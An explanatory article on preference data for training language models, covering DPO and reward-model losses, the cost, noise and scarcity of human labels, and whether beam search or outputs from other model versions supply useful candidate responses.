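# Enlarging scarce preference data for language models with beam search and outputs from other model versions

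## What is preference data, and how does it train a language model?

Preference data is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a mark on the better one. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already write fluent text, to make the model's answers closer to what people prefer. People have usually chosen the better response, and many datasets are small because these judgements are costly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to generate more pairs automatically. One is to take several responses from a beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts as the model writes. Another is to take responses from other versions of the model, such as an earlier checkpoint or a larger model of the same family.

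A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding method turns these probabilities into an actual response, for instance by drawing each token at random or by always taking the most probable one. The model under training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write the probability that a policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of its token probabilities:

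$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For a response of any length this product is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is a sum over tokens.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

A model fresh from pretraining does little but continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. SFT works token by token and contains only examples to copy. Preference training usually comes next and compares whole responses, so the model also gets examples of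 what to avoid.

Lambert illustrates differences of style with a prompt from a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A brisk response might say that the user will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one might first acknowledge the stress, then suggest a single practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. If a labeler reads both and prefers the warmer one, it becomes the chosen response $y_c$ and the brisk one becomes the rejected response $y_r$. Together with the prompt $x$, they form a preference pair, written as the triple $(x, y_c, y_r)$. The pair doesn't record why the labeler made that choice or how close it was.

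*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the model whose method later work followed. About 40 contractors judged responses, each ranking four to nine responses to a prompt at once to save time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily because each response occurs in several of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the model they were training overfitted within a single pass, so they had to keep all pairs from one prompt in the same training step. Thirty-six pairs from nine responses are therefore much less useful than 36 pairs from separate prompts.

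The contractors agreed with one another in 72.6 percent of cases. Because trained people disagree this often, it makes sense to treat a label as random and model its probability.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has an underlying reward $r$, a single number for how good it is, and that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

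$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another for the same prompt.

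Nobody can observe these rewards, and a reward model estimates them. Developers commonly take the SFT model and put a small layer on top that outputs one number for a prompt and response. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If an untrained reward model scores the warm response 0.4 and the brisk one 0.9, the difference is −0.5, the model's probability for the labeler's choice is 0.378, and the loss is 0.974. A training step raises the warm response's score relative to the brisk one's. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns which features chosen responses tend to have, and it can then score responses that no person has read. Its scores also reflect the noise in its data. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the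 labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model that training started from. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

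### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began with the objective of the older recipe, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has a known exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

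$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model:

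$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting $\beta\rho(y)$ in place of the reward in the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big)$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y_c)$ measures how far the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response above the reference model's, and $\rho(y_r)$ does the same for the rejected response. The margin is $\beta(\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r))$. The sigmoid converts the margin into the probability that a rater would pick the chosen response if the policy's implied rewards were correct. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is high when the probability is low. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

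Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the warm response and −1 for the brisk one. The policy then assigns the warm response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the brisk response about 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied preference probability is $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.693.

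Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change is weighted by how wrong the policy's implied ordering still is. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.426. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 0.18, so the pair would have little further effect.

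A policy can have a low loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows this by separating the policy's part of the loss from the reference model's. If the reference model gave the warm response a log-probability of −60 and the brisk one −50, the policy in the example would give them −58 and −51, and the brisk response would still be about 1,100 times as probable. The problem is common in practice. On one validation set, four well-known preference-trained models gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 40 to 42 percent of pairs. Length explains part of this, since chosen responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers a response's probability. With a correction for length, the figure was 53 or 54 percent, only slightly better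 than chance.

The same analysis shows where training should stop. If a share $\alpha$ of all raters prefers the chosen response, perfect optimization multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.574$, this factor is about 20, which matches the change in the example policy's odds. Most datasets, however, record only a single rater's choice or the majority's. DPO treats such a label as unanimous, which makes the optimal factor infinite, so the loss keeps pushing the odds higher.

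### On-policy and off-policy data

Both loss functions work with responses from any source, but the source affects the result. On-policy responses come from the current policy, and off-policy responses come from anywhere else, including people, other models and the policy's own earlier checkpoints.

Papers define "on-policy" differently. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy, whereas *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) classes even the outputs of the model before training as off-policy. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) has the loosest definition, which covers any response with a non-negligible probability under the reference model. This definition rests on the argument that DPO cannot learn from responses the reference model would never generate, because the implied reward of such a response goes to infinity and the weight on the pair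 goes to zero. That is true in the limit, but real language models give every token some probability, and at the first training step the policy equals the reference model, so the weight is 0.5 whatever the source of the pair. The argument is therefore better evidence that DPO has difficulty learning from very improbable responses than that it cannot learn from them.

A fixed dataset becomes off-policy during training even if the policy itself wrote every response in it, because each update changes the policy's probabilities while the stored responses stay the same. After enough training on pairs like the one about the presentation, the policy will seldom write the brisk answer. Training would then need a comparison between two warm answers, one of them perhaps too long or too soothing, but the dataset has none. Chen and colleagues measured a symptom of this mismatch. Early in training, as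 a policy got better at ordering the stored pairs, its newly written responses also won more comparisons. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

Preference pairs written by another model differ from the responses that the model being trained would produce. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. PPO avoids the problem by scoring new responses from the current policy throughout training. One can also pause DPO, generate a new batch of responses from the current policy, have them judged and resume training, but every batch needs new labels.

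Responses newly generated by the model being trained do not always help. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained three models with DPO, using either responses from an existing public dataset or the model's own responses. The same automatic preference model labelled both sets. They measured how often each model's answers beat reference answers, correcting for length.

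| Model | Before training | After one round, off-policy | After one round, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

On-policy pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they improved Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 slightly worse. After a first round on off-policy pairs, however, a second round added 12.5 points to Zephyr's score when it used Zephyr's own responses and 3.0 when it used more off-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues infer that a model early in preference training needs varied responses, while a more advanced one needs good responses close to what it already writes. Three models and one benchmark are limited evidence for a general rule about stages of training, but they do show that on-policy data is not always better.

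### Prompt, candidates and label

That experiment kept the labelling method the same and changed the responses. This is possible because a new preference pair has three parts that can come from different sources: a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label that marks one as chosen. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists people, language models and votes on public web posts as sources of both responses and rankings.

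Rafailov and colleagues used a classifier instead of human judges to label one of their datasets. They took the first few words of 25,000 film reviews as prompts, and a small language model wrote four continuations of each. The classifier, which detects positive sentiment, then ranked the continuations. Four continuations make six pairs, so the procedure yielded 150,000 pairs, whose labels are only as reliable as the classifier.

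The label may well be the most important part of preference data. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets and concluded that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the responses. The datasets also differed in size and prompts, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Beam search and other model versions supply candidate responses, but not preferences between them. Beam search ranks its candidates by probability, and the near-chance figures from Chen and colleagues give little reason to treat that as a ranking by quality. A response from a larger or later model has a known source, but it also comes without a judgment of its quality. Four new answers to the user with the presentation make six possible pairs, but neither loss function can use a pair until a person, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare responses)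 or a fixed rule has marked the better answer.

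## Why are preference datasets often small?

Preference datasets vary widely in size. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered over a million human comparisons for its chat models. The training pool for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, contains tens of millions of pairs, most of which software curated without a person checking each one. By contrast, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes seven experts who produced 5,386 pairs in about a year. Developers mainly lack reliable human labels on the responses of recent models, in the language and field they need.

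Dataset sizes are hard to compare because they are counted in different units. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, counts one prompt with two responses as one sample. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a "comparison" is a choice of the best of four responses. Each choice yields three pairs, so 233,319 comparisons amount to about 700,000 pairs, which overlap as heavily as those from the InstructGPT rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) counts votes that members of the public cast after talking to two models. The SHP dataset uses existing Reddit votes, so nobody had to pay for labels, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) gives its size as 385,000.

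| Dataset | Year | Source of the labels | Size | What the size counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 2022 | Human | 169,352 | Pairs |
| SHP | 2022 | Scraped Reddit votes | 385,000 | Pairs |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Human | Over 1 million | Pairs |
| Chatbot Arena | To January 2024 | Votes by users | About 240,000 | Votes, each on two models |
| PRISM | 2024 | Human | 27,172 | Comparisons |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Human | 9,125 | Pairs |
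| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Human | 40,476 | Pairs |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Human | 233,319 | Choices among four responses |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | Mostly synthetic, with under 500,000 pairs fully checked by people | Tens of millions | Pairs |
| Sencar and colleagues' expert set | 2026 | Human experts | 5,386 | Pairs, from 2,243 prompts |

### Price and time

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts annotator pay at $1.30 to $1.55 per human-labelled pair, excluding the cost of recruiting and managing the annotators. A synthetic pair costs 1.02 cents for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization, including the computing needed to write and label the responses. A budget of $10,000 would therefore buy about 6,500 to 7,700 human-labelled pairs, or between 515,000 and 980,000 synthetic ones.

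Other estimates vary widely. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team paid 10 to 70 cents a pair, while Lambert puts the 2026 price at $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter article on Meta's release, estimates that the company's preference data cost about $25 million at market rates, or up to $25 a comparison. That is an outsider's estimate, and Meta deliberately collected more long conversations as the project went on.

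Prices vary partly because some cover one judgement and others cover a finished label. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid each participant $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or 30 cents a judgement. Three people judged each pair, so a finished label cost 90 cents.

Labels also cost far more than the training that uses them. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. It cites a price of 50 cents to $1 per human annotation, so labels for those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The training used a cheap method on short mathematics problems, and DPO needs more computation per example, but even at a hundred times the price, training would still be much cheaper than the labels.

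Annotators spend most of their time reading. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen and let annotators uncover it with the mouse, which recorded how long they spent on each word. An average pair had an 84-word prompt and 272 words across the two responses. At the measured speeds of 315 to 338 milliseconds a word, reading both responses took at most about a minute and a half. Annotators often skipped the ends of responses, especially the one they rejected, so a quick judgement may rest on a partial reading.

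Newer preference pairs take longer to read. In HelpSteer3, the preceding conversation and both responses average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, up from 3,700 characters in HelpSteer2, which was released five months earlier. Annotators for Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each comparison took a minute and a half, it would cost $0.70 to $2.25, but these annotators had four responses to read, which may have taken longer.

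Collecting preference labels can also be slow, even when there is money to pay for them. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

### Disagreement between raters

One person's judgement is an unreliable label for many pairs of responses. De Langis and colleagues had three new people judge each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The new judgements matched the original label 59 percent of the time, close to the 63 percent agreement Anthropic reported for its own annotators.

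A simple calculation shows what it costs to reduce this noise. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 63 percent of the time, $p$ is about 0.755, so one label in four is wrong. The majority of three raters is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.85,$$

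and the majority of five is right about 90 percent of the time. Three times the money lowers the error rate from roughly 25 to 15 percent, and five times the money lowers it to 10 percent. The calculation is optimistic, because some raters disagree over taste. No number of extra votes produces a correct answer to a question that has none.

Wang and colleagues used this redundancy in HelpSteer3. Three to five annotators compared the responses in each sample on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers discarded a sample if any annotator had called both responses invalid. Otherwise they kept the three judgements closest to one another, and discarded the sample if even these were far apart. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is again perfect agreement. This is much higher than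 the alpha for HH, but the researchers measured it after removing outliers, so the two figures don't compare the annotators fairly.

Anthropic also filtered its data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, quotes the company's rule of excluding comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. A published dataset can therefore contain considerably fewer comparisons than its creators paid workers to judge.

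### Languages and specialist fields

A fairly large preference dataset can have very few samples in a particular natural or programming language. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3 has 8,063 samples in 13 languages, of which 30.2 percent are in Chinese and only 2.1 percent, or about 170, are in Indonesian. The programming part has 8,857 samples in 14 languages, including just under 100 for Rust. All the comparisons in Anthropic's HH are in English, as are 99 percent of those in PRISM. Among Chatbot Arena's conversations, 77 percent were in English and 5 percent in Chinese, and no other language reached 2 percent. Community Alignment is an exception, with 66 percent of its comparisons outside English, but it covers only five languages.

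These samples also need qualified annotators. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual samples. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web to check facts but not use language models.

Expert data accumulates slowly, as in Sencar and colleagues' dataset for training a model to answer in Arabic and English according to principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven people who had doctorates or were studying for them worked in three teams, each under a senior scholar. An expert entered a question, read answers from three language models side by side and marked each as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. An expert then wrote a better answer, rewrote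 a model's answer or adapted material from a scholarly source, and colleagues reviewed the result.

Forming the pairs took almost no extra work. If two of the three models had failed, one good answer formed two pairs, each with a different rejected response. The team kept 2,546 prompts, about seven a week for each expert, though the experts were paid by the sample and may have worked part-time. For 303 prompts, nobody had explicitly marked another answer as unacceptable, which left 2,243 prompts and 5,386 pairs. In 4,899 pairs (91.0 percent), the chosen response is an expert's work, which can include a light edit of a model's answer. In the other 487, both responses came from models. The pairs share just 2,357 different chosen responses, so the number of prompts is a better measure of the expert work than the number of pairs.

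To test the expert data, Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The baseline had none of the data, the second model had the expert answers in its supervised fine-tuning, and the third also had the expert pairs in its DPO training. The three team leads compared responses to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the second model in 51.3 percent of judgements and the baseline in 14.4 percent. The gain from adding the pairs was much smaller and not statistically significant, with the leads preferring the third model in 28.0 percent of judgements and the second in 20.9 percent.

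This is weak evidence against expert pairs. They made up less than 3 percent of the 195,000 pairs in the DPO stage, and the second model had already learned from most of the same expert answers, so the pairs mainly added examples of what to avoid. The judges also hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.142 over all comparisons and 0.036 for the comparison between the second and third models. All three judges had helped define the principles they applied, so disagreement is not limited to careless or untrained annotators.

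### Licences and privacy

Developers cannot use every existing preference pair. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of datasets labelled by GPT-4. For their own dataset, they chose response models whose licences allowed commercial use and reached a separate agreement with Mistral to use two more. They took prompts from logs of real ChatGPT conversations, had other models rewrite ChatGPT's turns, and filtered out personal information and harmful content.

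Companies also keep data private. Interconnects found no sign that Meta would release the Llama 2 preference data, so the million comparisons in the table don't ease the shortage for others.

### Old pairs and new models

Preference data becomes outdated as models improve. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses as training progressed. The share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the batches, while the share with a clear winner fell. Better models make labels harder to collect because annotators have to choose between two good responses, and close choices are more likely to need a second or third opinion.

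Lambert identifies two main difficulties with preference data, which are the cost and organisation of collecting it and the need for pairs from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues criticise HH partly because comparatively weak models generated its responses. Their own dataset has the same problem, since they chose its 17 response models in August 2024 and released it in March 2025. Old pairs may still be useful, since off-policy data helped Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

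Generating new responses during training keeps them current but takes a lot of computing time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the total computing time to a third, with comparable results, by choosing which prompts to use (*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*). A reward model labels the new responses, and if it learned from old human preference pairs, its labels still reflect old judgements.

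### Pairs from user-generated content

Another source of preference data is text that people have written for other purposes, such as reviews, blog posts and forum answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn each text into a question it could answer. If someone has explained why a cast-iron pan is best for steak, the question might be whether to use a grill, a pan or an oven. The model being trained generates several responses, and a judging model scores them using the original text as a reference. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

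The labels are still synthetic, but the judging model produced better ones when it had the reference text. Its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo on 202 test pairs rose from 55.2 to 65.6 percent. With about 60,000 texts, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected win rate from 17.1 to 35.9 percent. The same method reached 26.6 percent with prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, and no reference text. User-generated content can also provide data for a particular field. On questions about books, a model that Tan and colleagues trained on book reviews beat their general-purpose version in 26.3 percent of comparisons, lost in 19.3 percent and tied in the rest.

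### How many pairs does a training run need?

The number of preference pairs needed depends on the task. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, simulated scarcity with three datasets of a few hundred to a few thousand pairs. They measured how often a DPO-trained model identified the preferred response in pairs it had not seen. Accuracy was between 94 and 99 percent on two of the datasets, but between 52 and 55 percent on the third, which is hardly better than guessing. A few thousand pairs may be plenty when the chosen and rejected responses differ obviously, but far too few when the difference is subtle.

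For general helpfulness, gains continue into the tens of thousands. Tan and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of their data:

| Pairs | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 3,200 | 20.5% |
| 6,400 | 23.2% |
| 12,800 | 28.7% |
| 25,600 | 32.2% |

The source texts for these pairs had high quality scores, but lower-scoring and unfiltered texts gave nearly the same results, so in this range quantity mattered more than text quality. Reward models can also do well with tens of thousands of pairs. The best models from Wang and colleagues, trained on HelpSteer3, scored about 10 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than the best earlier results.

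More pairs do not always help. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set and saw almost no improvement, but performance rose steadily when they curated the additions. They credit most of the gain to human effort, although it went into only a couple of percent of the final pool and the largest improvement came in the automatic stage. The most likely explanation is that the human labels mattered because they guided the automatic curation. Qi and colleagues found that a carefully selected tenth of a dataset beat the full dataset in more than 67.5 percent of their tests.

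A large dataset can also lack the comparison that a developer needs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. When the researchers sampled four responses at random from a model, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values. Otherwise, an annotator who would have preferred such an answer could not show it. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values together raised the figure to 60 percent.

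The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, keeping the prompts and the judging method fixed. Models fine-tuned on randomly sampled candidates beat their original versions only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied candidates from a single model won around 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same LLM judge labelled the data and scored the results, which may inflate the win rates. But it judged both kinds of candidates, so the large difference in win rates comes from how the candidates were generated.

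## Does beam search give better candidates than random sampling?

Developers can get different candidates from the same model and prompts by changing the decoding method. Beam search is attractive for preference data because one search returns several different responses, all fairly probable under the model. It works well when valid outputs are few and short, as in recommending a product from a catalogue. For conversation, the few existing comparisons have conflicting results, and none shows a clear advantage for beam search.

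### Beam search step by step

Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question, and the model's first token is "Yes" with probability 0.5, "No" with probability 0.3 or "Maybe" with probability 0.2. A beam search of width 2 keeps the two most probable partial responses at every step, so it keeps "Yes" and "No" and drops "Maybe". It then extends each by one token. After "Yes", a full stop has probability 0.5, a comma has 0.4, and other tokens share 0.1. After "No", a full stop has probability 0.6 and a comma has 0.4.

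| Partial response | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Kept |
| Yes, | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | Kept |
| No. | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Dropped |
| No, | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Dropped |

The partial responses that the search keeps differ only in punctuation. Every response it can still reach begins with "Yes", although the model would begin with "No" three times in ten. *D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a collapse into a single lineage and attributes it to the prefixes that partial responses share.

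Beam search can also miss the most probable response. The search discarded "Maybe" at the first step, but if "Maybe" nearly always led to one particular sentence, that sentence would have a probability close to 0.2. The completions of "Yes," share 0.20 among them, so each could easily be less probable than the "Maybe" sentence.

Random sampling draws each candidate independently. In this example, two draws begin with different words 62 percent of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²). Two draws can also be identical, which cannot happen with beam search. If responses ended after the second token, two draws would be identical 15 to 19 percent of the time, depending on what follows "Maybe".

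Developers can make sampling more or less random. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Applied to the original probabilities, $p = 0.8$ would exclude "Maybe", which has probability 0.2, while $p = 1$ would keep every token.

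### Diverse beam search

Diverse beam search reduces near-duplicates by splitting the beam into groups and extending them one after another. It subtracts a fixed penalty from a token's log-probability for each earlier group that used the token at the same position. A penalty of 1 amounts to dividing the token's probability by $e$, about 2.72.

With two groups of one response each and a penalty of 1, the first group picks "Yes". For the second group, "Yes" now counts as 0.5 / 2.72 = 0.18, less than the 0.3 for "No", so it picks "No". At the next step, the first group adds a full stop. That lowers "No." from 0.18 to 0.07 for the second group, so it picks "No," at 0.12. The search returns "Yes." and "No,".

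The candidates now usefully give different answers, but they also differ needlessly in punctuation, because the penalty applies to tokens at a position and ignores meaning. No penalty value produces the pair "Yes." and "No.". The second group moves to "No" only if the penalty exceeds log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51, but it keeps the full stop only if the penalty is below log(0.18/0.12) = 0.41. A penalty between 0.22 and 0.51 returns the same near-duplicates as plain beam search. Below 0.22, both groups return "Yes.", so diverse beam search with a weak penalty doesn't guarantee distinct responses.

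A strong penalty can push later groups into odd wording. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found incoherence and sudden changes of topic in the output of diverse decoding methods of this kind.

### Why the most probable response may not be the best

Beam search looks for probable text. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider it a good choice for translation and summarization, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, but a worse one for dialogue and stories. Longer responses are less probable, so an uncorrected search favours short ones. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces this bias but doesn't make the text less bland. Wang, Xu and colleagues also describe the output of such search methods as repetitive and overly predictable, whereas people regularly choose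 words to which a model assigns low probability.

The number of good answers also matters. A source sentence determines most of what its translation must say, so the most probable translations tend to be paraphrases of one another, and many of them are right. A chat prompt allows a much wider range of answers. Suppose that a model responds to the user panicking about a presentation with specific, helpful advice 99 percent of the time and with the stock reply "You'll do great!" 1 percent of the time. If the advice can take a million equally probable forms, each has a probability of about one in a million, and the stock reply is about 10,000 times as probable as any of them. Random sampling would produce the stock reply about once in a hundred draws, while a perfect search for the most probable response would produce it every time.

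Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, tested whether a model assigns higher probability to better responses, using pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, gave the chosen response a higher log-probability per token than the rejected one in 45.1 percent of pairs. This is worse than guessing and lower than the length-corrected figures of Chen and colleagues.

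Very low probability may still help to weed out broken text. Under GPT-2, the rejected responses in HH had an average perplexity (higher means less probable) of 121, compared with 21 for the chosen ones. A few garbled responses could produce such a large difference in the averages.

### RRHF and its choice of decoding method

RRHF appeared in 2023 as a simpler alternative to PPO. Before training, the researchers generated four candidates for each prompt and usually added the two responses already in the dataset, making six responses and up to 15 pairs. A public reward model trained on the HH data scored all the responses, and the policy learned to rank them in the same order.

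The policy's own score for a response $y_i$ is its log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

If $r_i$ is the reward model's score, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

A pair contributes to this loss only while the policy ranks its two responses in the wrong order. Suppose the reward model prefers the warm answer about the presentation, but the policy gives it an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the brisk answer −0.9. The pair contributes 0.3 until the policy starts to close that gap, and nothing once the warm answer has the higher value, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin. Unlike DPO, RRHF needs no reference model. A second term in the loss trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response, as in SFT. With beam-search candidates, removing the ranking term lowered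 the final reward from −1.03 to −1.14, so comparing candidates improved on imitating the best one alone.

The same reward model scored the trained policies on held-out prompts. Higher scores are better, and all but one of the averages are negative. Alpaca scored −1.18 before any of this training.

| Responses used to train Alpaca | Reward after training | Average reward of the best response per prompt |
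|---|---|---|
| Dataset responses only | −1.31 | −1.28 |
| Diverse beam search only | −1.08 | −1.02 |
| Dataset and beam search | −1.03 | −1.00 |
| Dataset and diverse beam search | −1.02 | −0.95 |
| Dataset and random sampling | −0.96 | Not reported |

The dataset responses alone made Alpaca worse because they scored lower on average than what the model already wrote. Adding Alpaca's own candidates improved the result by almost 0.3. Plain and diverse beam search performed about equally well. Three runs with diverse beam search gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, an average of −1.03, so the gap of 0.01 in the table is well within the variation between runs. Plain beam search scored higher for two other starting models, with −1.27 against −1.34 for the original LLaMA and −1.14 against −1.19 for a version of Alpaca with further SFT.

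Yuan and colleagues write that diverse beam search performed best for Alpaca among the methods that generate candidates before training. Their main results contradict this, since a model trained on top-p samples scored −0.96, better than all three diverse beam search runs. They set $p$ to 1.0, so this was ordinary random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. However, they mention no repeat runs for random sampling.

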